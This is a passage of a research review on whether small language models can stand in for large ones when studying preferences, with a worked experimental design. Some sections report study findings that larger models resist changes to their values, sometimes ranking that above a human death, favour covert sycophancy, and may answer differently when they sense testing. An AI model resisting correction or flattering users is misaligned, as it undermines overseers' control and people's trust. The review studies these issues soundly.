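| Claims with a reliable tag influence later answers more (Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 70M) | Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | Yes |
| Models put short phrases first even without training on datives (Yao and colleagues, 125M) | None | Unknown |
| Models prefer the usual order of modifiers without direct examples (Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld, 52M) | 350M, trained from scratch | Yes |
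| Labelling bad text during pretraining improves later behaviour (Korbak and colleagues, GPT-2 small design) | None; Tice and colleagues added documents about AI at 6.9B instead | Pretraining text also shaped behaviour, but labels remain untested |
| A new behaviour spreads more by task than by subject (Askin and colleagues, GPT-2 small design) | 14B, fine-tuned | Mostly, but the small model's task involved no harm |
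| A student with the same starting weights picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated data (Cloud and colleagues, digit network) | Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | Yes, but whether the weights must match is disputed |

Krestnikov's result on random and coherent errors has been tested most directly in larger models. Krestnikov trained Qwen3-style models with 418 million parameters on larger corpora of the same kind, using three seeds for each type of error. The models assigned 56.3% of the probability to the correct answer against random errors and 49.7% against a coherent rule. The contrast persisted in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, but those above 474 million had only two seeds per condition. The amount of training also didn't increase in proportion to model size, so these runs can't show whether the preference grows or fades with scale.

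None of these checks reaches frontier scale. Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs used about 2.3 × 10²² operations each, about 22,000 times fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The billion-parameter models in *DataDecide* used about 700,000 times fewer than that estimate. Khaddaj and colleagues found that agreement between small and large models weakened on some tests when the compute gap was only 370-fold, and they compared losses, which are probably easier to predict than preferences.

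## Which properties of large models do small ones lack?

None of the small models described so far has shown a choice preference, a stable tendency to pick some outcomes or tasks over others. Small models also differ from commercial chatbots in how they respond to instructions, whether they reason before answering, what they know about themselves, and what training they receive after pretraining. The apparent size of these differences depends partly on the test.

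### Fitting utilities to choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known test of choice preferences. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. In each prompt, they gave a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked it to answer with the letter of the state of the world it would prefer. They usually asked each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a program to pick the most informative ones, mainly pairs where the model's preference seemed nearly even and the outcomes had been compared few times so far.

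They then looked for a set of utilities, one for each outcome, that would explain the choices. In the Thurstonian model they used, the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ with variance σ². If *d* is the difference between two outcomes' means and *s*² is the sum of their variances, the model should choose the first outcome with probability

$$\Phi(d/s)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher mean 84% of the time. The researchers judged the fit by how well the utilities predicted held-out choices.

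No set of utilities can fit cyclic preferences. Suppose a model picks a kayak over a parrot, a parrot over a horse, and a horse over a kayak. The kayak would need a higher utility than the parrot, the parrot than the horse, and the horse than the kayak, which is impossible. An agent with these preferences that starts with the kayak could also pay a small fee to swap it for the horse, another to swap the horse for the parrot, and a third to get the kayak back, losing money without gaining anything.

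Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models produced cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, less than 1% of the time. A model that chose at random would produce them 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible results of three pairwise choices are cycles. The utilities fitted to the models' choices also predicted held-out choices better as models became larger. Mazeika and colleagues count 23 models, although their appendix lists 33, the smallest with half a billion parameters.

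The cycle rate measures decisiveness as well as consistency. A model with a consistent ranking that follows it in only 70% of its choices would still produce cycles 21% of the time, and would have to follow it about 99% of the time to bring the rate down to 1%. Some of the improvement in larger models may therefore come from following a ranking more reliably rather than from having a more consistent one.

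### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model never receives the goods it says it would like, such as a kayak, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offered 20 models a choice of tasks and made them do the one they chose. The smallest was Llama 3.1 8B, and the most capable were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In one experiment, the models chose between two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words, while others were creative, such as writing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. This gap grew with capability, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. Among nine that don't reason, the correlation was 0.58 and not statistically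 significant.

In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all of them most favoured "leisure" questions, which the researchers had designed to draw out the sort of text models write when they can write anything. They tended to avoid ethical judgements and product recommendations. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not want to hear, a tendency the researchers call covert sycophancy. The wording of the leisure questions may have added to their appeal, because they were the only questions in this comparison that an AI had written, and the models generally preferred well-written questions.

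The last experiment used tasks from GDPval, a benchmark covering 44 occupations. Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest, though the rankings varied more between models for these tasks than for the questions.

More capable models had stronger preferences in both experiments, and their choices between questions contained fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67 with capability). But some models strongly favoured whichever option came first, and others whichever came second. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first professional task by odds of 257 to one. When Wang and colleagues excluded the seven models with the strongest position biases on these tasks, the correlation between capability and cycles was only −0.25 and not significant. They prefer the unfiltered results because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever their cause.

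Requiring a model to do the task it picks makes the choice more realistic, but may not give the model a stake in the result. A person who picks a tedious task has to sit through it, but a model only generates more text, and nobody knows whether that is bad for the model.

### Why a very small model can't take these tests

Mazeika and colleagues' test requires a model to understand two descriptions, compare them and give the letter of the one it favours. A ten-million-parameter model trained on children's stories would probably continue the prompt as a story. Its probabilities for "A" and "B" would reflect how the stories used those letters, not what the options described. Wang and colleagues' test also requires the model to do the work, which could mean converting 160 temperatures. Even Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models never solved a multi-step arithmetic problem.

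One could compare the probabilities of "I want a kayak" and "I want a horse" instead, but that would measure a likelihood preference. Training the model on examples of choices could teach it the format, but would also teach it what to choose.

It is unclear how large a model has to be to have coherent preferences. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers from models' choices how much they would pay for things. Llama 3.2 3B always picked the first option, so its choices did not depend on what was on offer. Llama 3.3 70B had a weaker order bias, and GPT-4o had little or none. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) excluded models below about eight billion parameters because they expected coherent preferences only above some minimum capability. Even the half-billion-parameter model on Mazeika and colleagues' list is 50 times the size of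 a ten-million-parameter one, and it had been trained as a chatbot.

### Do the choices reflect stable preferences?

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison between countries with different answer options. Without a neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. When they added "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair. In survey questions given to five models, they also found that reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the answers by more than a typical difference between countries.

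Mazeika and colleagues had already argued, in partial defence, that models pick the same letter in both orders when they are indifferent between the options. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders. But it consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns same-letter answers into ties, which improved predictions of held-out choices. The utilities also changed little when the researchers varied the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels, though they checked this only in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

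The car example shows that a model with an order bias can still have preferences when the options differ enough. It doesn't show that the model uses the letter to express indifference, because a habit of answering "A" would also decide the choice when the preference is weak. Either way, a model that always picks the first option has no measurable choice preference.

Trhlik and colleagues found that the task surrounding a choice affected models' preferences more than the wording of the choice did. They asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The ranking of 50 outcomes was similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large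 in one context as in another. These ratios are unstable when a utility is close to zero, so the changes in rank are probably more reliable evidence.

#### Stronger and weaker versions of an outcome

A utility function fitted to a fixed list of outcomes may not extend to new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 "ladders", each containing seven versions of an outcome from least to most desirable. For example, a model that prefers a treatment that eases a disease over a new city park should also prefer a cure for that disease over the park. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes and checked whether the model ever chose a better version less often than a worse one.

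When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But when they compared those versions with other outcomes, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences contained no fall. Larger models did not do consistently better. With reasoning off, the three sizes of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3%, from smallest to largest. A Ministral model with three billion parameters scored 58.2%, almost the same as the largest GPT-5.4 with reasoning on.

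These scores are hard to interpret because a sequence that stays flat also passes. A model that rejected all seven versions of an outcome would get a perfect score without responding to the differences between them. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but its choices showed a significant upward trend in only 58% of sequences, the lowest share of any model. It may have had preferences too strong for any version to overturn, or it may have been largely insensitive to the differences. The results are good evidence that choices can be inconsistent, but weaker evidence about which models are most coherent.

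#### Choosing an outcome without working for it

Consistent choices may also have little influence on other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome each entry would fund preferred the one written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

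The models could improve their work when told to, since entries written after an appeal to perform well beat those written without it 76.8% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the largest models gave their highest-utility answer to more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. But naming a painting only requires a choice, and writing a better essay takes something more like motivation. So small models lack the consistent choices of large ones, but it is doubtful that even the large models' choices amount to goals.

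### Following the prompt over training

Small models can use their context. Joshi and colleagues' four-layer transformers changed their answers depending on which agent was named at the start of an equation. Following a prompt that contradicts their training seems to be harder for small models. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) gave models examples with reversed labels, such as "negative" for favourable reviews. Large models tended to adopt the reversed labels, while small ones mostly kept to the usual meanings.

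Trhlik and colleagues' results suggest that sensitivity to context still increases with capability. They compared each outcome's rank between pairs of contexts and found significant differences in 12% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the rankings of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters changed more than those of a Llama model with 70 billion, so size isn't the only factor. A preference that appears under every prompt in a small model may therefore appear under only some prompts in a large one.

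### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can change their choices. In Ajayi and colleagues' test, switching reasoning on raised the scores of the three GPT-5.4 models by 33, 20 and 17 percentage points, with the largest gain in the smallest model. The effect was only four points for Claude Opus 4.6 and two for Nemotron 3 Super, and GLM-4.5's score fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

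Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models had less than half as much position bias as other models when choosing questions, and about a quarter as much when choosing professional tasks. They suggest that reasoning lets a model consider both options more fully, but the two groups also differ in age and general capability. Krestnikov's small models learned to write out the steps of a calculation, but weighing one outcome against another requires much broader knowledge.

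### Knowledge of itself and of being tested

A chatbot's training data includes text about AI systems, and the chatbot can often recognise that it is one. Some outcomes in these tests affect the model itself, such as being shut down or having its values changed. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their preferences. Such results also depend on context. Trhlik and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in five contexts. In a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death when the death was in any of six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions in a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

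Recent models can also often tell when they are being tested, according to several 2025 studies cited by Wang and colleagues. A model might then give the answer it expects evaluators to want. Wang and colleagues think this matters less for their experiments, because it is hard to guess which of, say, two questions about everyday life an evaluator would want the model to choose. Trhlik and colleagues note that they can't separate a change in what a model prefers from a change in what it thinks the user expects.

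A model trained only on arithmetic has no information about AI systems or evaluations. Researchers therefore needn't worry that it is behaving well because it is being tested, but they also can't use it to study that behaviour. Adding text about AI to the corpus might give a model that knowledge, and doing so changed the choices of Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models. But a much smaller model might learn the same phrases without applying them to its own situation.

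### Long reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use long reinforcement learning runs to improve reasoning and coding. The model must already solve some of the problems when a run starts, because otherwise there are no correct answers to reward. Small models can be trained this way on tasks they sometimes complete, but not on most of the tasks that developers use for large models.

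There is little direct evidence about how this stage affects choice preferences. Wang and colleagues argue that training rewards don't explain an aversion to tedious work, which developers presumably want their models to do. They attribute covert sycophancy to training on human ratings, but they had no pretrained versions of their models to compare against. Yang and colleagues measured a different behaviour, ordinary sycophancy, and found that most of it appeared before preference training, which is a reason to doubt this explanation.

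Ajayi and colleagues tested one pretrained model, GLM-4.5 Base, which scored 10.1%, compared with 79.5% for the chatbot version with reasoning off. That gap probably exaggerates the effect of later training. They scored the base model on its exact probabilities, where even a tiny dip counts as a fall, but scored the chatbot on its answers over 20 trials, where ties are much more likely. The comparison also covers everything that happened after pretraining, not just reinforcement learning.

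### Do new properties appear suddenly?

Researchers use "emergent" in two senses. Wang and colleagues use it for a property that nobody deliberately trained into the model. Others use it for a property that small models lack and that appears abruptly above a certain size. If such jumps are real, they can't be predicted by studying a small model.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time will answer correctly about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per token, that rises to 11%, and at 95%, to 60%. As accuracy per token improves gradually, the score stays near zero and then rises steeply.

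Ajayi and colleagues' measure has the same property. If each of the six steps up a ladder has a 90% chance of avoiding a fall, the whole sequence passes 53% of the time, but if each has a 99% chance, it passes 94% of the time. On a smoother measure of how closely the choices followed a rising curve, every model, including the pretrained one, scored between 0.85 and 0.97 out of 1.

Variation between random seeds can also produce apparent jumps. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained transformers on synthetic tasks many times and found that some runs learned a task while others of the same size failed. The share of successful runs changed gradually as models grew, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden breakthrough. None of the comparisons of choice preferences above included models retrained with different seeds.

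If a jump comes from how a property is scored, small models become more useful, because a smoother measure may detect the beginnings of the property in them. If it comes from the random seed, researchers can train many small models and study the few that develop the property. In either case, a choice test is still unsuitable for a model that can't read the options, because a smoother measure of its answers would only describe its habits with the letters "A" and "B" more precisely. A smoother measure also can't supply knowledge or later training that the model never had.

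### Absent, too weak or reversed

A small model can fail to show a property of a large one in three ways, and each supports a different conclusion. One is that the small model lacks the property, as a model trained only on arithmetic lacks choice preferences. Extra runs will not reveal the property in that case, and we can't conclude anything about larger models from the negative result.

A property may instead be present but too weak to measure. Krasheninnikov and colleagues needed 50 seeds to establish that their 70-million-parameter model learned more from definitions with a reliable tag, and five seeds might well have shown no effect. In Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments, small models scored at chance on a multiple-choice test, but their loss still showed which corpus was better. More runs or a finer measure can help, so a null result should come with an estimate of the smallest effect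 the experiment could have detected.

Small models are most misleading when an effect is reversed in the large model, because the small model's result is clear but wrong for the large one. Later training caused such a reversal in Tice and colleagues' models, where examples of misaligned AI in the pretraining text raised the rate of misaligned choices on some questions before chatbot training but lowered it afterwards. An experiment on a small model that had only been pretrained would have shown the opposite of the final effect on those questions.

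Some reversals are only apparent. Krestnikov's smallest models seemed to favour random errors over correct answers, but a model that is bad at arithmetic spreads probability across many wrong answers without preferring them.

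## What is traded away at toy scale, and how should a study be designed?

Researchers who experiment on small models give up realism to gain control, and how much the lost realism matters depends on what they want to claim. König and colleagues offer a way to assess this using the effect τ(*a*, *y*; ψ) defined earlier, which is the average outcome *y* with a change *a* minus the average without it, under a training recipe ψ.

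Suppose ψ is the recipe for training a large chatbot, *a* is adding a million newspaper articles to its corpus, and *y* is how often the model's answer agrees with newspaper-style text when two sources conflict. If *y* is 64% with the added articles and 58% without them, the effect is six percentage points. Nobody can afford to train such a model many times, so researchers have to estimate the effect more cheaply.

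### Four kinds of validity

König and colleagues borrow four tests of such an estimate from the social sciences. *Statistical validity* means that the result would hold if the experiment were repeated. With only one model per condition, a six-point difference could come from the random seeds. *Internal validity* means that the change being studied caused the difference. If the added articles also made training longer, the model may favor newspapers because it learned more overall.

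*External validity* is whether an effect found under one recipe holds under another. A small model might rely on formal style because it knows too few facts to judge the content, while a large model might not. *Construct validity* is whether the experiment measures what it is meant to measure. A test of trust in newspapers that compares two versions of an invented biography may instead detect a preference for formal wording.

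Small models do well on the first two tests, because researchers can train many of them and change one thing at a time. Their main weakness is external validity, and more small runs can't fix it. Suppose an effect is two points at 10 million parameters, four at 100 million and six at a billion. It could keep growing, level off or reverse in larger models, and all three fit the data equally well. König and colleagues conclude that researchers have to check by training at a larger scale. A good theory, or a long record of similar predictions that came true, can also make the extrapolation more reasonable.

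Their analysis assumes that the small model keeps the original change and the original outcome. A synthetic corpus usually replaces both, which threatens construct validity too. In Krestnikov's experiments, wrong numbers in arithmetic stand in for misinformation on the web, and a share of probability over a list of answers stands in for what a chatbot would tell someone. With primes marking the substitutes, the result carries over only if

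$$\tau(a,y;\psi)=\tau(a',y';\psi')$$

Krestnikov's models with up to 3.08 billion parameters test part of the step from ψ′ to ψ. They provide no evidence about the other two substitutions because they were trained on the same kind of arithmetic. Fine-tuning a large model keeps the target model but makes the change after pretraining instead of during it, and the result can depend on the fine-tuning recipe.

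### Exact measurement or natural text

Arithmetic allows exact measurement, which natural text rarely does, because a program can list every false answer. Replacing each name at random produced too many false versions for a usable test, but consistent replacement leaves only one, so it should be easier to measure. Krestnikov tried this on 384 Wikipedia paragraphs with a single entity each, but only 25 had true and false completions of equal length. On those 25, models trained on consistent replacements gave the original an average of 52.4%, with a spread of 4.0 points between runs. This result is consistent with no preference, but also with a preference of a few points. Even models trained only on unaltered text gave the original about 70%, when a perfect score would be close to 100%.

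The trade-off is much milder for preferences between wordings. Yao and colleagues took their datives from natural text and had only two forms of each to score. A researcher who mainly cares about natural text might therefore do better to study a choice between two clear options than to look for a natural version of the arithmetic experiment.

### More seeds or larger models

Training one model with three billion parameters takes about as much compute as training 36 models with 86 million parameters each on the same amount of text. Each large run therefore uses compute that could have gone to many repeats of a small one.

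In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five sizes of the Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, until they had ten seeds of each. The seed changed both the starting weights and how documents were grouped into batches. Average accuracy was mostly similar across seeds, but individual answers often differed. Agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a test with four equally common answers, two models would then give the same answer about 62% of the time. A model's average preference may therefore be reliable even if its preferences on individual items are not.

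Two of the ten largest models also failed during training, with sudden jumps in loss and drops in accuracy. If a fifth of runs fail this way, a study with four seeds has a 59% chance of at least one failure. Measures of gender bias also varied widely between seeds, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to small or poorly designed tests rather than to real differences in bias.

Some effects are so large that this variation doesn't matter. *ReScraper* (2026) trained five 400-million-parameter models on each of two web corpora, and the worst model from one corpus scored higher than the best from the other. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 to strengthen its preference for prepositional datives with certain verbs. The shift ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 across five seeds, compared with −0.02 to 0.06 in the control.

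Other effects change sign from one seed to another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a first phase of training on synthetic data helps models with three billion parameters. This phase improved most practical skills in all three seeds. The paper also used BLiMP, which measures a likelihood preference: whether models assign higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones. The effect on BLiMP ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across seeds, so a single run could have shown either a loss or a gain.

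#### How many seeds are enough

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two corpora at the usual 5% significance level, the number of seeds per corpus is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. An effect half as large needs four times as many seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a case of this when fine-tuning a model with 35 billion parameters. It estimates that an effect of 6.3 points would need about 11 seeds per condition, and one of 3.2 points about 40. These estimates are rough, since they come from three runs that differed only in their seed. In the same three runs, the share of the model's reasoning written in Greek didn't vary at all, so the number of seeds has to suit the measurement as well as the model.

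Fixing only one source of randomness doesn't reduce the variation between training runs much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million parameters and found a standard deviation in loss of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the order of the data varied. It was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order did.

Averages can also hide the split described earlier, where some runs learn a task and others of the same size fail. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, saw this split in small transformers trained to add long numbers, using hundreds of seeds. They saw it again when they reset the last layers of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it further on a mixture with 10% multiple-choice questions. Of 80 such models, some scored almost zero and the others scored at or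 above the 25% expected from guessing. The split also appeared in the loss, so it didn't come only from marking answers right or wrong.

Suppose half of all runs score 90% and half score 10%, regardless of the corpus. With four seeds per corpus, there is still a 29% chance that the averages for two corpora will differ by at least 40 points. Researchers should therefore publish the score of every run, and train more seeds if the scores fall into two groups.

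### Repeated data, tokens and learning rates

Krestnikov's main corpus contains only 10,000 short texts. If most are about as long as the published example, training went through them roughly 30 times. Repetition helps a small model learn the arithmetic and makes the 50% baseline exact for the training problems, but the score may partly reflect memorized answers. Large models usually train on most of their pretraining text only once, so a single pass is more realistic.

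A single pass also leaves a small model less competent. Models with 86 million parameters trained on correct solutions alone scored 99.7% on problems they had seen repeatedly, but 91.0% on new problems after less than one pass through a larger corpus. The two tests used different problems, so the gap isn't due to repetition alone. A reasonable compromise is to train once on a large corpus and report scores for both seen and new problems.

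The choice of tokens also affects the measurement. All of Krestnikov's aggregate shares for mathematics come from models that read single characters, while commercial models use longer pieces of words. Characters make it easy to match answers for length, but a false answer that is one character shorter is also a whole token shorter, which gives it an advantage. When Krestnikov retrained the smallest models with a vocabulary of 1,000 word pieces, the correct solution's win rate against a coherent error rose from 43.5% to 49.3%. This supports the view that the earlier shortfall came from length. Krestnikov didn't measure the aggregate share with the new vocabulary, so the preference for correct solutions over random errors still needs testing with word pieces.

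Researchers face a similar choice with learning rates. Using one rate for every corpus keeps the comparison simple, while tuning the rate for each corpus is closer to what developers do. Wang and colleagues found that their proxy models ranked corpora differently at different learning rates, and that batch size and the amount of training mattered less. Their study took more than 20,000 runs, which few preference researchers could manage, but repeating the main comparison at a second learning rate takes far less compute. Researchers who tune the rate should choose it by test loss, because choosing it by the preference score would let them select the result they expected.

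### Two designs of the same size

Krestnikov's comparison of two architectures shows why matching models by size isn't enough. Both models had a little over 400 million parameters and took the same test on new problems.

| Probability share of the correct answer | GPT-2 design, 413M | Qwen3 design, 418M |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with random errors | 51.2% | 56.8% |
| Trained with one coherent false rule | 50.5% | 50.2% |
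| Trained on correct solutions only | 93.8% | 97.9% |

The two GPT-2 models trained with random errors scored 52.3% and 50.1%, on either side of a baseline that could be as high as 51.3%. Krestnikov calls this result inconclusive.

The architecture may affect the preference. But Qwen3 differs from GPT-2 in several ways, including how it tracks token positions and normalises activations, so the comparison doesn't show which feature matters. The GPT-2 models were also worse at the arithmetic. When trained only on correct solutions, they scored about as well as GPT-2 models half their size.

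A rough correction suggests that this accounts for only part of the gap. If we subtract the probability that each design gave to false answers even without false training examples, the shares become about 53.0% and 57.5%, and the gap falls from 5.6 points to 4.5. This assumes that models trained on contradictions give the same stray probability to false answers as models trained on correct solutions, which nobody has established.

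A fairer comparison would match the architectures by ability. Researchers could train GPT-2 models on correct solutions until they score about 98%, then train new ones on the contradictory corpus for just as long. If the new models' preference still fell well short of Qwen3's, the architecture would be a more likely cause.

### A worked design

Krestnikov's selector experiment did not establish whether a predictable false answer draws probability away from the correct one or just makes the model worse at arithmetic. A follow-up could test whether correct answers have an advantage when the model can't predict which false answer it will see, and whether the false answer gains that advantage when the model can predict it.

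The researcher first generates 500,000 training problems and 2,500 test problems and saves both lists. Every corpus uses the same problems in the same order. In the three contradictory corpora, the same half of the problems have false answers. All the errors come from one list of ten offsets, and the researcher keeps only problems whose correct answer and ten possible false answers are all the same length.

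| Corpus | How it picks the false answer |
|---|---|
| Clean | It contains no false answers |
| Random | A separate random sequence picks one of the ten offsets |
| Selector | The last digit of the first number picks the offset |
| Single rule | The same offset applies to every problem |

Unlike in Krestnikov's experiment, the false answers in the random and selector corpora are equally varied, and the separate random sequence keeps the problems identical.

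The models use the Qwen3 design with 90, 200 and 420 million parameters. Training each size on four corpora with four seeds takes 48 runs. The main outcome is the correct answer's aggregate share on the test problems, scored against all ten false answers in every condition. A model that has learned the arithmetic and only reproduces the frequencies in its training data would score 50% on the contradictory corpora and 100% on the clean one. The researcher also saves the absolute probability of every answer, which the original experiment didn't keep.

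The final step is to train a three-billion-parameter model on the random corpus. This run alone could disprove the prediction that the share stays above 50% in a larger model. Checking the difference between corpora at this size requires a second run on the selector corpus, and checking the model's arithmetic requires a third on the clean corpus.

#### The budget

One pass through 500,000 such texts is about 93 million characters, judging by Krestnikov's corpus. The 48 small runs would take roughly 6.3 × 10¹⁸ operations in total, and each large run about 1.7 × 10¹⁸. At a hundred trillion operations a second, the small runs would take 18 hours in total and each large run five. Small models rarely use a processor that efficiently, however. Krestnikov's runs averaged 33 minutes at less than half this length, which suggests about 60 hours for the 48 small runs. A hundred hours on one H100 should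 cover everything, including three large runs.

The compute needed depends heavily on how many tokens the models train on. Wang and colleagues mostly used 20 tokens per parameter, a common guideline for efficient pretraining. At that ratio, the 48 small runs would take about 1,200 hours even at full speed, and a single large run would take about 3,200. The shorter schedule is feasible, but a null result from the large model could mean that it needed more training.

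#### What each part can support

| Part of the design | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The same problems in every corpus | The false answers caused any difference between corpora |
| Four seeds | A difference of about three points or more is unlikely to be chance |
| The clean corpus | A low share elsewhere isn't just poor arithmetic |
| The stated 50% baseline | A higher share is a preference, beyond copying frequencies |
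| Saved absolute probabilities | The lost probability went to the selected false answer, or elsewhere |
| Three sizes | The effect grows, shrinks or stays level between 90 and 420 million parameters |
| The larger model | The effect extends to three billion parameters on this kind of arithmetic |

The three-point figure assumes that scores vary between seeds about as much as Krestnikov's did at 418 million parameters. Detecting a two-point difference would take about eight seeds per corpus.

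The researcher should decide before training which results would count against the hypothesis. One is a share of 50% or less on the random corpus at a size where the clean models score at least 97%. Another is a difference of less than three points between the random and selector corpora. This comparison is informative only if the models have learned the selector, which means they give the selected false answer much more probability than the other nine.

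The absolute probabilities could count against the explanation even if the share falls as predicted. If the correct answer loses probability but the selected false answer doesn't gain it, the model has probably become less certain about the arithmetic.

The single-rule corpus is a further check because its false answers are at least as predictable as the selector's. If only predictability matters, the correct answer should do no better against the single rule than with the selector. In Krestnikov's experiments, it did better against a coherent rule than with the one-digit selector, which suggests that something else is involved. But those conditions used different false answers and scoring lists, so they weren't directly comparable.

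None of these results would show that a model treats misinformation on the web in the same way. Testing that requires natural documents, and probably an outcome measure closer to the questions people ask chatbots.

### Would mid-sized open models be a better use of effort?

Some developers publish a model's training data and checkpoints along with its final weights. These models avoid two of the main weaknesses of toy models, because they learned from natural text and the larger ones can follow instructions. Studying the published versions also requires no new training. Van der Wal and colleagues released about 7,000 checkpoints from new training runs, along with the data in the order each model saw it. A researcher can use these to find out when a preference appears and whether it appears with every random seed. For example, Van der Wal and colleagues cite earlier work in which Pythia models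 developed adjective-order preferences early in training, at about the stage when induction heads form.

However, researchers can use published data to count the examples behind a preference, but not to remove any. Comparing different models doesn't solve this, because they differ in many ways at once. For example, König and colleagues point out that newer models need less compute to reach a given benchmark score. This might reflect better architectures, but newer models' training data also increasingly resembles the benchmarks. Few models are fully documented, and combining several families averages over effects that may differ between them.

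In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) makes a stronger case for synthetic tasks. Training models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens is already expensive for a university, yet chance alone can change their benchmark scores by 2–4%. These models do no better than chance on even the simplest two-step problems, such as giving a person's birth year when told they were born in the same year as someone else. Synthetic tasks, by contrast, showed clear differences between architectures in models as small as GPT-2 small. Allen-Zhu compares these tasks to the frictionless planes of physics, and reports that preliminary runs with 1 to 8 billion parameters agree with several of the synthetic results.

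That record is encouraging, but it concerns architectures and skills such as reasoning. No finding about preferences from synthetic data has a comparable record on natural text. The argument from noise is also weaker for large effects on preferences, such as the dative shifts in GPT-2, than for small benchmark gains.

A middle course is to add an experiment to a single larger training run. Researchers could insert invented claims into ordinary web text, including contradictory versions of some, and compare the model's preferences afterwards. One run could provide thousands of comparisons. However, König and colleagues point out that every document changes the same parameters, so training on one claim can affect the result for another. This is a particular problem for preferences, because a model that learns to discount one source may also discount the others.

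Small models trained from scratch are the better place to start when studying what causes a preference, because researchers can remove the suspected cause and train again. Once an effect is clearly larger than the variation between seeds, another toy experiment adds little. The money would be better spent on further training an open model from a published checkpoint, using natural documents with the same contrast written into them.
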